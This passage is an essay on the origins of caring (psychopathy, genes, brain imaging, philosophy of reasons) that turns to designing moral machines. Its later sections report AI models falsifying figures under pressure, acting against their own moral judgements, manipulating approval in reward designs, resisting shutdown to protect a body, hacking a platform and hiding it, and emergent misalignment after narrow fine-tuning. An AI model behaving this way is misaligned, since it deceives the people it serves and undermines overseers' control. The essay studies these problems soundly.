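Eva Kimonis and colleagues have since adapted a standard programme by coaching parents to be warmer, to rely more on rewards, and to teach their children about emotions. In a 2022 trial, they randomly assigned 43 families of callous young children to the standard or the adapted version. Children in both groups behaved better by the end of the programme, but three months later behaviour had begun to worsen again in the standard group and not in the adapted group. The trial was small and the follow-up was short.

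Dadds and colleagues tried a more specific remedy by teaching children to recognise emotions. In their 2012 trial of 195 children, this did not help on average, but it improved both empathy and behaviour among the callous children. This result is encouraging for the attention theory, but researchers who divide a trial into subgroups are more likely to find a benefit by chance.

Even the successful trials mostly measure behaviour, and a boy who stops hitting his sister to get a sticker may care about her no more than before.

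### Brain damage before a child has learned

Learning also depends on having the necessary brain tissue at the right age. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage as small children. A vehicle had run over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other at three months. Both lied, stole, and neglected their own children, apparently without guilt, although they had grown up in stable, middle-class homes and their siblings had no such problems.

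Anderson's two patients reasoned about moral problems like young children, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, unlike most people who injure the same region as adults. The two patients may never have learned what people injured as adults had learned before their injuries.

A later study points the same way as these two cases, which could easily be exceptions. In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues asked a small group of patients whose vmPFC was damaged while they were growing up about hypothetical self-serving acts that broke a rule or hurt someone. These patients approved of such acts more often than healthy people did. Patients whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected the acts much as healthy people did, while a group of psychopathic people resembled the patients with early damage. This is good evidence that people need the vmPFC more to acquire ordinary moral judgement than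 to keep it.

Psychopathy is not necessarily a form of early brain damage, since most psychopathic people have no visible injury. Anderson's patients also stole impulsively and covered it up clumsily, so they would have struggled to steal from a trust fund for twelve years.

### How far these causes separate the trustees

A plausible explanation for the calculating trustee is that he inherited a fearless temperament, other children's tears bothered him little, and his parents praised him too rarely to make up for it. Some evidence supports each step, but no study has followed the same people from their encounter with the dragon at 18 months to a decision about someone else's money. Callous toddlers often don't become callous adolescents, and Waller and colleagues describe the stability of these traits as modest to moderate at best.

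Knowing these causes would not let us pick out the thief with much confidence either. Suppose we could perfectly measure the combined effect of all common variants on antisocial behaviour, and that both this effect and the behaviour follow a bell curve. If common variants account for 7.7% of the variation, a man with an above-average genetic risk has a 59% chance of being more antisocial than average, compared with 50% if genes made no difference. Real genetic scores are less accurate, typically accounting for between 0.1% and 3% of the variation in behaviour, according to *A common neural signature between genetic and environmental risk for mental illness*. Even 3% would raise the chance only to about 56%. If the twin studies are right that 67% of the variation in callousness is genetic, someone who knew every genetic effect perfectly could guess whether a person is more callous than average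 and be right about 80% of the time, but nobody has that knowledge.

Scientists know even less about how the loyal trustee became loyal, because most of this research is about what goes wrong in callous children. The closest large genetic study, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), pooled data from up to 1.14 million people on traits including agreeableness, which covers kindness and cooperation. In an earlier version, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, common genetic variants accounted for between 4.8% and 9.3% of the variation in each of the five personality traits studied. Agreeableness also does not determine whether a trustee takes the money.

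## Whether knowing the parts explains why one person cares and another does not

A critic could accept everything that researchers have found about genes, learning and brain areas and still argue that they have left out what we most wanted to know:

1. The known mechanisms show how a brain uses the weight it gives to other people's welfare.
2. To explain why one person cares and another does not, we have to explain why their weights differ.
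3. Nothing we now know determines what weight a particular person has.
4. So we cannot yet explain why one person cares and another does not.

The premise about known mechanisms, if anything, overstates what we know. The drift-diffusion model shows how a weight could turn an offer into a choice, but most of the evidence about where the brain does this is correlational. A trustee who rules out theft before she compares her options may not be using a weight at all.

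People differ in how much weight they give a stranger's money relative to their own. *Supplemental Appendix for Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025) summarises experiments in which people divided money with a stranger 50 times, as the price of giving varied. Of 148 students at Berkeley, 40% gave their own money more than 95% of the total weight, and only 8% weighted the stranger's money about equally with their own. Among 309 American adults under 40, the figures were 16% and 37%. Studies of students may therefore overstate how selfish other people are.

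But presumably very few of those Berkeley students would rob a child, so a low weight can't be the only thing that distinguishes the calculating trustee. He must also lack, or be able to ignore, whatever stops most selfish people from stealing.

### Whether a low weight is an explanation

Explaining a theft by saying that the thief gave little weight to his victim's welfare seems circular. A would-be doctor in a play by Molière reasons the same way when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep.

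The doctor's answer does give some information, though, because it attributes the sleep to the opium and not to the late hour. Similarly, if we know that the trustee gave the child's loss a low weight, we can rule out that he took the money by mistake, in a panic, or without realising that she would suffer. "Her loss counted for very little with him" is a reasonable explanation of why he stole. It doesn't explain why he doesn't care, because giving her loss very little weight is the same thing as not caring. So the premise that we must explain the weights is true if we are asking about caring, but we can explain some thefts without explaining the weights.

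Even then, the weight has to predict something besides the choices researchers calculated it from. Hutcherson and colleagues showed with their 51 men that it does this well within a single game. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk sorted people into three types in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2018). Two types valued other people's money, one much more than the other, and the third resented being worse off than others and was otherwise selfish. Someone's type predicted their new choices nearly as well as their individual weights did.

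The predictions are much worse outside the laboratory. *Variability in repeated economic games* cites a meta-analysis by Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez, in which behaviour in economic games correlated at only 0.14 with social behaviour in the field. The correlation was 0.03 in their own experiment, which tested the same people in both settings. If these measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.14 means that someone more generous than average in a game has a 54% chance of being more generous than average outside it.

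These correlations are low partly because a single act in the field depends on a lot besides character. Someone may give nothing to a beggar because she has no coins on her. A record of many acts would probably correlate better with the games. Until someone has shown that it does, a weight measured in a game is weak grounds for explaining what a person does with a trust fund.

### How long a weight lasts

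If people's weights changed from week to week, there would be no lasting difference between the trustees to explain, only a difference in their situations. *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games* points out that standard models of social preferences implicitly assume that people make the same decision whenever they face the same task.

*Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures* (Frei, Wehrli and colleagues, 2025) tested how stable people's preferences are over four years. The researchers recruited 1,009 Americans online in 2015 and invited them back five times. Each time, people made six decisions about how to divide points between themselves and a stranger. The points were worth small amounts of real money. In one decision, the chooser gave up a point for every extra point the stranger received. The researchers used the decisions to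 score each person on a scale from competitive to altruistic.

People's scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. With a correlation of 0.58, someone in the more generous half has about a 70% chance of still being in that half four years later. Some of the apparent change is measurement error, because scores taken just a week apart correlated at 0.79. If we treat all of that week's difference as error, the underlying preference has a four-year correlation of about 0.58 / 0.79, or 0.73.

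The weight a person puts on others is therefore fairly stable, though less so than the broad personality traits that Frei and colleagues also measured, most of which had correlations above 0.75. Behaviour in single games, such as how much people gave away in the dictator game, varied more over time than their scores did.

Decisions about whether to consider the stranger at all were steadier than decisions about how much. The choice between altruism and competitiveness had a four-year correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.24 for the choice between fairness and self-sacrifice and 0.31 for the choice between selfishness and spite. Frei and colleagues conclude that considering others is an underlying tendency, while the form it takes depends more on the situation. This would fit the contrast between the trustees, but hardly anyone in the sample was very altruistic or very competitive, and when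 people differ little on a measure, small measurement errors easily change their order.

### Predicting individuals from their brains

If something in the brain determined how much a person cares, we should be able to measure it and predict what he will do. *Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known attempt to predict crime this way. The researchers scanned 96 men before they left prison in New Mexico. During the scan, the men pressed a button whenever they saw an X and tried not to press it when they saw a K. The X appeared 84% of the time, so it was easy to press for a K by mistake. The researchers measured how strongly the anterior cingulate cortex responded to these mistakes, then followed the men for up to four years.

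Men with a weak response had about twice the odds of re-arrest, after adjustment for age, psychopathy scores, drug use and other risk factors. But Aharoni and colleagues cautioned that this result did not show whether the measure was suitable for predicting what an individual would do.

They also divided the men into two equal groups by the strength of the response. Poldrack (2013), in *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?*, notes that 60% of the men with weaker responses were re-arrested, compared with 46% of those with stronger responses. A parole board that predicted re-arrest for everyone in the first group and no one in the second would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 53% if it had predicted re-arrest for everybody.

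Even this result is optimistic, because it comes from testing the rule on the same men whose data suggested it. Aharoni and colleagues had published their data, so Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford could run a stricter test. They repeatedly fitted a model to data from 90% of the men and tested it on the rest. On a scale from 0 (perfect predictions) to 1 (completely wrong ones), the model's error was 0.214 without the brain measure and 0.207 with it.

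*The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, Allen's 2021 dissertation, supervised by Aharoni, tested the measure on 538 other offenders. The measure did not significantly improve predictions of men's re-arrest within four years. In women, it was associated with re-arrest for non-violent crimes, but in the opposite direction, so that a stronger response meant a higher risk. That result was barely significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.046) and would not have been significant on a two-tailed one. Adding the brain measure to the model raised the chance that it gave a woman who was re-arrested a higher risk score than a woman who wasn't, from 68.1% to 69.5%.

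*Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare*, a 2026 overview, is more encouraging. It puts the accuracy of existing tools at 65–75% and cites studies in which biological measures raised it to as much as 82%. Allen notes that several of the earlier studies had between 44 and 127 participants and could not test their models on new people, so I expect the higher figures to fall.

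These studies also measured something other than concern for others. Pressing a button by mistake may be a sign of impulsiveness, but the calculating trustee does not act on impulse. A good predictor also need not explain what it predicts. In one of the studies in the overview, previous convictions were among the most useful predictors, but they are a poor explanation of why someone commits crimes.

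### How large the studies need to be

Small samples are a problem for nearly all research that links differences between people to differences between their brains. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. Its main analysis correlated the brain structure and connectivity of 3,928 children with 41 measures, mostly of thinking skills and mental health. The typical correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated in a second sample was 0.16.

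Brain imaging studies usually have about 25 people, and a study that small can easily miss such an effect or greatly exaggerate it. Chance alone can make its estimate of a correlation wrong by as much as 0.5 in either direction. Only the top 1% of links had correlations above 0.06, and researchers would need about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, or 9,500 if they corrected for testing the whole brain.

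Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that studies do not always need thousands of people. They agreed with Marek and colleagues about studies that test one brain feature at a time, but thought they had been too pessimistic about models that combine many features. When they tested such models on people whose data had not been used to build them, samples of 75 to 500 people were enough for five of the six characteristics they tried. The characteristics were age and various thinking skills, so we don't know whether the result would hold for concern for others. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* (2026) reports a failure to reproduce links between personality and connectivity, but does not conclude that there are none.

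The size of a link matters more to the argument about the trustees than whether the link replicates. Spisak and colleagues calculate that a model that explains 1% of the variation in a trait would replicate 80% of the time with 801 people. But such a model would correctly classify someone as above or below average only about 53% of the time. Radecki and colleagues' model of cortical surface area explained about 8% of the variation in prisoners' interpersonal and affective traits, so it would classify people correctly about 59% of the time.

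So the premise that nothing we know determines a particular person's weight is true, but an explanation may not have to determine it. We can explain a heart attack by decades of smoking even though many smokers never have one. Similarly, we could explain why the trustees differ without a scan that identifies thieves, if we found a cause that is present in one, absent in the other, and responsible for the difference.

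Researchers do sometimes find such a cause. When a law-abiding person starts stealing after a brain injury, the injury may explain the change. Marek and colleagues do not demand huge samples for studies of brain damage or of changes within one person, as they do for other studies, because the effects are usually larger. We have no comparable explanation for two healthy trustees who have always differed, so the argument's conclusion still holds.

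### Whether reasons are beyond the reach of any mechanism

Some philosophers would say that the brain is the wrong place to look for the explanation. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates is in prison awaiting execution. He says he is sitting there because he thought it right to accept the sentence. The arrangement of his bones and sinews doesn't explain it, since the same bones and sinews would have been in Megara or Boeotia long ago if he had thought it best to run. He couldn't have stayed without a body, but that doesn't make his body the reason he stayed. We could say the same of the loyal trustee, whose neurons could just as easily have moved her fingers to type in a transfer to her own account.

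In *Free Action* (1961), A. I. Melden gave a more technical argument that motives are not causes. We must be able to identify a cause separately from its effect, as we can with a spark and a fire. But we can't identify a motive without mentioning the action it is a motive for. The trustee's desire to leave the fund alone is, by definition, a desire to do what she then does.

Donald Davidson answered this argument in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. A trustee might love the child and also fear an audit. Either would justify leaving the money alone, but perhaps only the fear affects what she does. Davidson argued that a reason we act on, unlike one we merely have, causes the action. He also thought that Melden had confused events with descriptions of them. "The cause of the fire caused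 the fire" is true by definition, but the spark it refers to still started the fire.

Davidson's reply has been very influential, and the example of the two motives is hard to answer in any other way. But it leaves a difficulty, which he himself described in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. He realises that he could let go, and the thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man on purpose. Davidson despaired of specifying the kind of causal path that makes an act intentional. Research on mechanisms might help, since a desire that acts through comparison and planning presumably takes a different path through the brain from one that unnerves the climber and loosens his grip.

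In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson argued that every mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. He therefore did not expect neuroscientists to find a strict law connecting concern for children with a type of brain state. His reason was that we decide what people believe and want partly by what makes sense given the rest of their beliefs and desires, and physics has no counterpart to that. If he is right, two loyal trustees could have the same reason and quite different brain states. No fixed rule would then translate brain scans into reasons, though a causal explanation of what either trustee did would still be possible.

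### Where the meaning of "a child's future" could be

A separate objection is that the trustee's reason is about a particular six-year-old and a university education that hasn't happened yet, and no brain area contains either. Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) gives this some support. He imagined a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical make-up. A person there could have the same brain states as someone here and still mean something different by "water". Similarly, the trustee's thoughts are about this child partly because of her dealings with the child, and a brain scan would not reveal that.

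However, the bank's computer also keeps a record of the fund. No single transistor means "$10,000 belonging to the child", but the overall pattern does, because of how the bank created it and what the bank uses it for. That pattern can cause the computer to refuse a withdrawal. So the lack of this meaning in any single part does not show that the whole system lacks it. Looking for the brain area that contains a child's future is probably misguided for the same reason.

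The meaning itself might still make no difference. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske noted that when a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of her words has no effect on the glass. Perhaps the trustee's neurons likewise affect one another only through their electrical and chemical properties. Dretske answered that learning can give meaning a role. If a brain state reliably indicates that another child is upset, and for that reason comes to control whether a toddler lets go of a toy, then what the state indicates helps to explain why her brain is wired as it is. This fits the research on how children learn from one another's distress. Nobody has worked out in comparable detail how Dretske's account would apply to a thought about a university place twelve years away.

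In any case, turning from mechanisms to reasons would not explain why the trustees differ. If we ask the loyal trustee why she left the fund alone, she might say, "Because it's the child's." The calculating trustee knows that too. Her answer explains what she did, given that such things matter to her, but not why they don't matter to him. An anti-Humean might say that he has failed to appreciate what the child's claim requires, but we would still want to know why he failed and she didn't, and so would have to ask again about temperament, upbringing and the brain.

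### Height and the sum of many small causes

Physiologists know in some detail how children grow taller. Near the ends of the long bones, cells in the growth plates divide and swell, and bone then replaces them. This happens in everyone, so it doesn't explain why one woman is ten centimetres taller than another. In 2022, a study of 5.4 million people by Loïc Yengo and colleagues identified 12,111 common genetic variants associated with height. Almost all of them had tiny effects, but together they accounted for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry.

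Caring may be similar. Imagine that 1,000 independent causes each push a person's concern for others up or down by the same small amount, with equal probability. If the loyal trustee is one standard deviation above average and the calculating trustee one below, she has about 516 causes pushing up and he has about 484. No single cause would explain why she is loyal. The two would typically differ on about 500 causes, of which some 266 would push her concern up and his down, and 234 would do the opposite.

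The list would still be a kind of explanation, since the causes together do produce the difference. But we would learn from it only that more of the causes favoured caring in her case, whereas when we explain how a sodium channel opens, we can see why each stage leads to the next.

A single cause can sometimes explain why someone is short, and the same is probably true of why someone doesn't care about others. A mutation in one gene causes achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in infancy may similarly explain why some people behave immorally. But most short people don't have achondroplasia, and most callous people have no visible brain damage.

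Adding up the causes may not fully explain why one person cares and another does not, for two reasons. First, the causes of callousness may interact. A fearless toddler may provoke harsh treatment that makes him worse, or praise may cancel a risk he inherited. The order of events in his life could then matter as much as their number. Second, many distant causes can act through a few nearby ones, as genetic variants that affect height often act through the growth plates. Thousands of genes and experiences might influence how much a trustee cares mainly by changing, say, how strongly the striatum responds to money gained at someone else's expense. Researchers could then explain mechanistically how that response leads one trustee to steal and another not to, but explain only statistically how the two came to respond differently.

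To find such a bottleneck, researchers will probably have to follow the same people as their concern for others changes. Marek and colleagues recommend this approach in general and point out that brains, unlike genomes, change over time and that researchers can ethically intervene on them. In Frei and colleagues' study, enough people changed over four years to suggest that researchers would have changes to follow.

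## What this means for building machines that act morally

If nobody can fully explain why one trustee cares about the child and another does not, it may seem far too early to build a machine and trust it with the fund. According to this argument, a machine will act morally only if its builders give it whatever makes people act morally, and they can't do that until scientists have found it.

Engineers often manage without this kind of knowledge. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) pointed out that machines were learning the structure of language from large amounts of text, with no built-in grammar. A program needn't feel nostalgia to translate "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" Railton suggested that general-purpose learning might also let machines pick out what matters morally in a situation. Language models, which learn from vast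 amounts of text to predict what comes next, have since provided much stronger evidence for the point about language than was available in 2020.

This defeats the argument as it stands, but morality is harder to check than translation. A bilingual reader can spot a bad translation by reading it, whereas a loyal trustee and one who fears an audit produce the same bank statements for years. Those statements don't determine which trustee a machine trained on them will resemble once the audits stop. So builders don't need a description of the brain tissue behind concern, but they do need to know what they want the machine to do and have tests that distinguish it from conduct that only looks the same.

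*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need not resemble ours as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the AI has a dangerous option. That seems right, but nobody can list all those situations in advance.

### Teaching a machine people's verdicts

The most direct design is to train a machine to predict people's verdicts on many situations. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system called Delphi, which was trained this way on 1.7 million examples from existing datasets in which crowdworkers had judged everyday situations. The design relies on the finding that people largely agree about simple cases, so their verdicts have a pattern to learn.

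*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to Jiang and colleagues, objected that the data mixed moral verdicts with other kinds of judgement. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is medical advice, and its answer to drinking coffee as a Mormon was "you shouldn't", which is a religious rule. Most four-year-olds can tell a convention about pyjamas from a moral rule against hitting, but "you shouldn't" alone doesn't show which kind of rule applies.

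Later models' ratings of how moral an act is closely match people's. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports correlations between 0.91 and 0.98 for three open models. But some open models also tended to rate the same sentences as less grammatical and less moral, as if both ratings came from a single scale of goodness.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to people and models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of three human annotators in 88% to 89% of cases. Any two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time, which implies that a typical annotator sided with the majority about 94% of the time. The 94% is inflated because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. By this measure, the models' judgements are nearly as typical as a person's.

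The annotators and models also chose the principles behind their verdicts from a list that included harm, honesty and keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two answers as the number of principles in both divided by the number in either. For everyday wrongs, the overlap between a person and a model averaged 0.35, from which they conclude that agreement on verdicts can hide different moral reasons. But the overlap between two people was only 0.42. The three leading models and their rivals stood out more for how much they agreed among themselves, with an overlap of 0.69 within the leading group.

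Models differ more clearly from people when they have to infer someone's motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared how five models and a group of people judged a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet about it. On a six-point scale, people rated the doctor's character 1.23 points higher for reporting, and every model's ratings rose too. But people thought the doctor who reported was no keener to help others (a change of −0.01) and somewhat more hostile to colleagues (+0.66). The models rated the doctor's wish to help 0.65 to 3.52 points higher for reporting, with no consistent change in hostility. Such a model might soundly judge the trustee who leaves the fund alone but miss that she is afraid of an audit.

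A machine that matches the majority view is also least helpful on dilemmas that divide people, where they most need guidance. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched people's judgements on dilemmas where people agreed, but failed to capture the range of opinion where people disagreed.

Even if a model's moral judgements agreed perfectly with people's, it would still be difficult to tell whether the model was reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this difficulty, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Researchers faced a similar difficulty with the psychopathic offenders who could sort acts as other people would. For both people and models, the natural next step is to look at what they do.

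### Whether models act on their verdicts

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether small open models act against their own judgement. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. The hospital will get a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, if the figure is below 30. When asked which option Dana should choose, one model, OLMo-3, consistently picked the honest figure. But when it was told "You are Dana" and asked to reply with one letter, it picked 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

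In 19% of a set of such scenarios, OLMo-3 mostly chose the option it had judged wrong. The figure was 10% for versions with no bonus or other pressure, and 58% when the model was instructed to do wrong. Reblitz-Richardson selected these scenarios because the model's answers to them varied or contradicted its judgement, so 19% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in general.

The model gave the wrong option an average probability of 44% when acting and 26% when judging, a gap of 18 percentage points. Much of this gap comes from the question format, because the model reasoned before judging but had to act at once. The gap was 12 points even without any pressure, and pressure added only about five points (95% confidence interval 2 to 9).

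Meta's Llama-3.1 also showed a gap, but the test detected none in three other models. One of these, Tulu 3, started from the same weights (internal settings) as Llama-3.1 and differed only in its post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. Whether a model acts on its verdicts therefore depends at least partly on its post-training.

Reblitz-Richardson describes another experiment that found much more inconsistency. In 2025, Strakhov and a co-author listed as Claude gave nine models the same dilemmas as theoretical questions and as situations in which to act, and 48% of the choices changed. Some changes were probably random, because the experiment drew only one answer of each kind. When they had to act, models also became more cautious more often than they became bolder, so a changed choice is not always a failure to live up to a principle.

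Larger models also sometimes act against their stated judgement. Reblitz-Richardson cites tests from 2025 in which leading models acknowledged in their reasoning that an act was unethical and then did it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between models' moral judgements and their actions widens sharply when they act on their own and face conflicting goals or social pressure.

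### The comparison with psychopaths

A system that gives ordinary moral verdicts and then breaks its own rules seems a lot like a psychopath. Somewhat similar things help both. Psychopathic prisoners lost less money in a card game when it made them pause, and both models with a gap between their verdicts and their choices made fewer bad choices when they first had to reason about what was at stake.

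But experiments on psychopathic traits measure indifference by how willing people are to let others suffer for their own gain. In the shock task, someone with a low κ takes real money and lets a stranger suffer. OLMo-3 gets nothing from Dana's bonus. When it enters 29 minutes, it may be predicting what a frightened employee would do, as a novelist might. That would still be dangerous in a model with access to a hospital's records, but it wouldn't be a preference for its own gain over other people's welfare. A language model can also play the loyal trustee in one conversation and the thief in the next, so it may not have a single κ to measure.

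Real psychopaths are also poor models of a ruthless machine. Many are impulsive, and some give up money to punish an unfair offer. People who worry about a powerful AI that pursues its goal with no regard for anyone usually imagine something closer to the calculating trustee.

Railton finds hope in the imprudence of psychopaths. If people who lack moral sensitivity also have trouble with attention, self-control and foresight, moral sensitivity may be so bound up with intelligence that removing it from a machine would make the machine less capable. The human evidence gives this little support, because the standard checklist for psychopathy counts impulsiveness towards a diagnosis. Railton concedes that manipulative people can be clever and successful, but replies that they exploit communities of knowledge and can't build them. A machine that could only exploit such communities would still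 be dangerous.

The lesson about evidence does carry over to machines. A parole board can learn little about how a psychopathic offender will behave from his correct answers about right and wrong. Similarly, a model's high score on a test of moral verdicts is weak evidence of how it will behave with access to a bank account.

### Rewarding a machine for other people's welfare

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, wants to build motivation into machines from the start. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and striatum, and a steering part in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part contains innate drives, such as hunger and pain, that reward or punish the learning part. Byrnes thinks that compassion grows out of drives like these, and that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learned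 as brains do would need its own version of them. He expects that an AGI without them would be a "ruthless sociopath AI".

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two drives that Byrnes might copy into an AI. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. Approval Reward does the same when the friend is thinking about you, and over time it produces pride, a self-image and respect for norms. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's pain or pick fights.

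Sympathy alone could go badly wrong, because a machine that wanted only to make people feel good might drug them. Approval is supposed to prevent this. Here is a simplified version, with invented numbers:

reward = s × (the child's pleasure) + (the family's approval)

Suppose that managing the fund honestly gives the child 2 units of pleasure and earns 5 units of approval, while keeping her blissfully drugged gives her 10 units of pleasure but earns −5 units of approval. If s is the weight the machine puts on her pleasure, honesty is worth 2s + 5 and the drugs are worth 10s − 5, so the machine stays honest as long as s is below 1.25. But if it can persuade the family to approve of the drugs as warmly as they approve of honesty, it will choose the drugs at any s above zero.

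Byrnes recognises both problems. He thinks some range of strengths for sympathy should do some good without overwhelming everything else, though he doesn't know what that range is. He also worries that a machine might slowly change people's norms until they accept its goals. He answers that approval, at least in people, produces more than a wish for praise. Someone can take pride in honesty when nobody is watching, or care how she would look to a cartoon character, whom she would gain nothing by manipulating.

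Two more of Byrnes's worries have close parallels in research on people. The machine might care about the wrong things, such as teddy bears, or fail to care about people, just as human concern falls with social distance. People's honesty may also depend on a small chance of getting caught. If so, a machine powerful enough never to get caught would have no reason to stay honest. Byrnes thinks some pride would survive such an imbalance of power, but only if builders created it in the right way.

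The design relies on the theory that children learn to avoid hurting others because seeing distress is unpleasant. The best evidence for an innate caring circuit comes from galanin cells in the mouse hypothalamus. It is still a conjecture that human concern for strangers works this way. In a discussion of *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes attributes sociopathy mainly to weak Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward. That fits some findings on psychopathy but doesn't explain why the prisoners kept turning over losing cards.

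Builders have one advantage over neuroscientists, because they don't need to discover why people differ in how much weight they give to others. They would set the weight themselves, through the reward the machine learns from. But the machine could learn the wrong lesson from that reward, just as a toddler scolded for snatching toys may learn not that snatching is bad but that being seen is bad.

### Giving a machine something to lose

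In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues argue that recognising or imitating feelings is not enough to make a robot act morally. A robot with only those abilities could still harm people, just as a torturer can know exactly how much his prisoner is suffering and continue. They propose giving the robot a vulnerable body, or some equivalent, so that it has to protect itself and can respond to harm to others partly as it responds to harm to itself.

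In 2024, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man ran a small computer simulation in which each agent had to keep its own energy at a healthy level. Agents learned to help a partner only when the partner's bad condition also worsened their own. Being able to observe the partner's energy was not enough.

The human evidence for this design is mixed. People with more psychopathic traits minded shocks less, both for a stranger and for themselves, as we might expect if concern for others builds on concern for oneself. But patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex worked about as hard as other people for their own rewards and less hard for a stranger's, so having something to lose is evidently not enough to produce concern for others. It may not be necessary either, since a good nurse doesn't have to share her patient's pain. Railton thinks a machine could model people's inner states and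 give weight to their goals without reliving their experiences.

Someone who shares another's distress can also relieve it by looking away. Most of the women who watched Elaine's apparent shocks left when they easily could, unless she seemed similar to them. A robot might likewise turn off its camera. A robot that protects its own body also has a motive to resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

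### Putting human control first

Microsoft takes nearly the opposite approach in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and must stay within the scope people have authorised. The code ranks above the policies of the business that runs the model, which rank above the user's instructions. A model should fail a task if it can finish it only by breaking the code, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

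Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that Microsoft also calls its models "not conscious" in the code and rejects the idea that they might deserve welfare. Anthropic, in its equivalent document for Claude, expresses deep uncertainty about Claude's moral status. Microsoft has not yet trained any models on the code and plans to use a revised version from 2027. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company asked for comments on questions including how to cement the right values in a model and how to be more concrete about "human flourishing".

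This design depends least on neuroscience because it doesn't require people to know the machine's motives. Audits, courts and the power to dismiss a trustee can keep a family's fund safe even if nobody can see what the trustee really wants. Similarly, if the machine turns out to have bad motives, people can stop it and try again.

A code that puts control first can still fail, for example because the people in control may be thieves. Railton argues that capable machines that can't question their goals are more dangerous to build than ones that can. He notes that children of three or four already challenge an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Microsoft's draft partly addresses this problem with absolute limits that no customer can override, such as a ban on helping with weapons.

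Second, rules can be wrong for a particular case. Reblitz-Richardson also tested models on scenarios in which waiting for the written approval a rule requires would harm someone who isn't present. When the models reasoned before responding, OLMo-3 and another model became more likely to follow the rule, while Llama-3.1 became more likely to contact the person who could approve an exception. We would probably want a trustee to contact that person if the child suddenly needed an operation, provided that someone answered in time.

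The last problem is getting the model to follow the code. A model could describe the ranking perfectly and still act against it, which is the same gap between knowing and doing. When a model doesn't cooperate, people can control it only as well as they can enforce the code. Reuters says that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done.

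### How a narrow lesson can change a model's character

Whichever design developers choose, training can teach the machine more than they intend. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave models further training on computer code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans.

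*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that models in the original experiments gave bad answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The bad answers therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws, much as people's judgement of someone who puts white powder in a friend's coffee depends on what that person seems to intend.

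A likely explanation is that a model learns many characters from the text people write, and that the flawed code makes a malicious one more prominent. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes supporting research by Soligo and colleagues, who found that different kinds of bad training data, such as harmful medical advice and risky financial advice, changed models internally in nearly the same way. They argue that it is easier for training to make a model bad in general than bad in one area.

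We have no good reason to expect the same of people. An accountant who learns one dishonest trick may well become more dishonest, but nobody has shown that he would start to favour enslaving humanity.

### Finding and changing character inside a model

At each step, a language model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, which we can think of as its internal state. Researchers can average the states that go with a trait, such as malice, subtract the average for states without it, and obtain a direction. Pushing the state along this direction usually brings out the trait. To remove the direction's influence, they calculate

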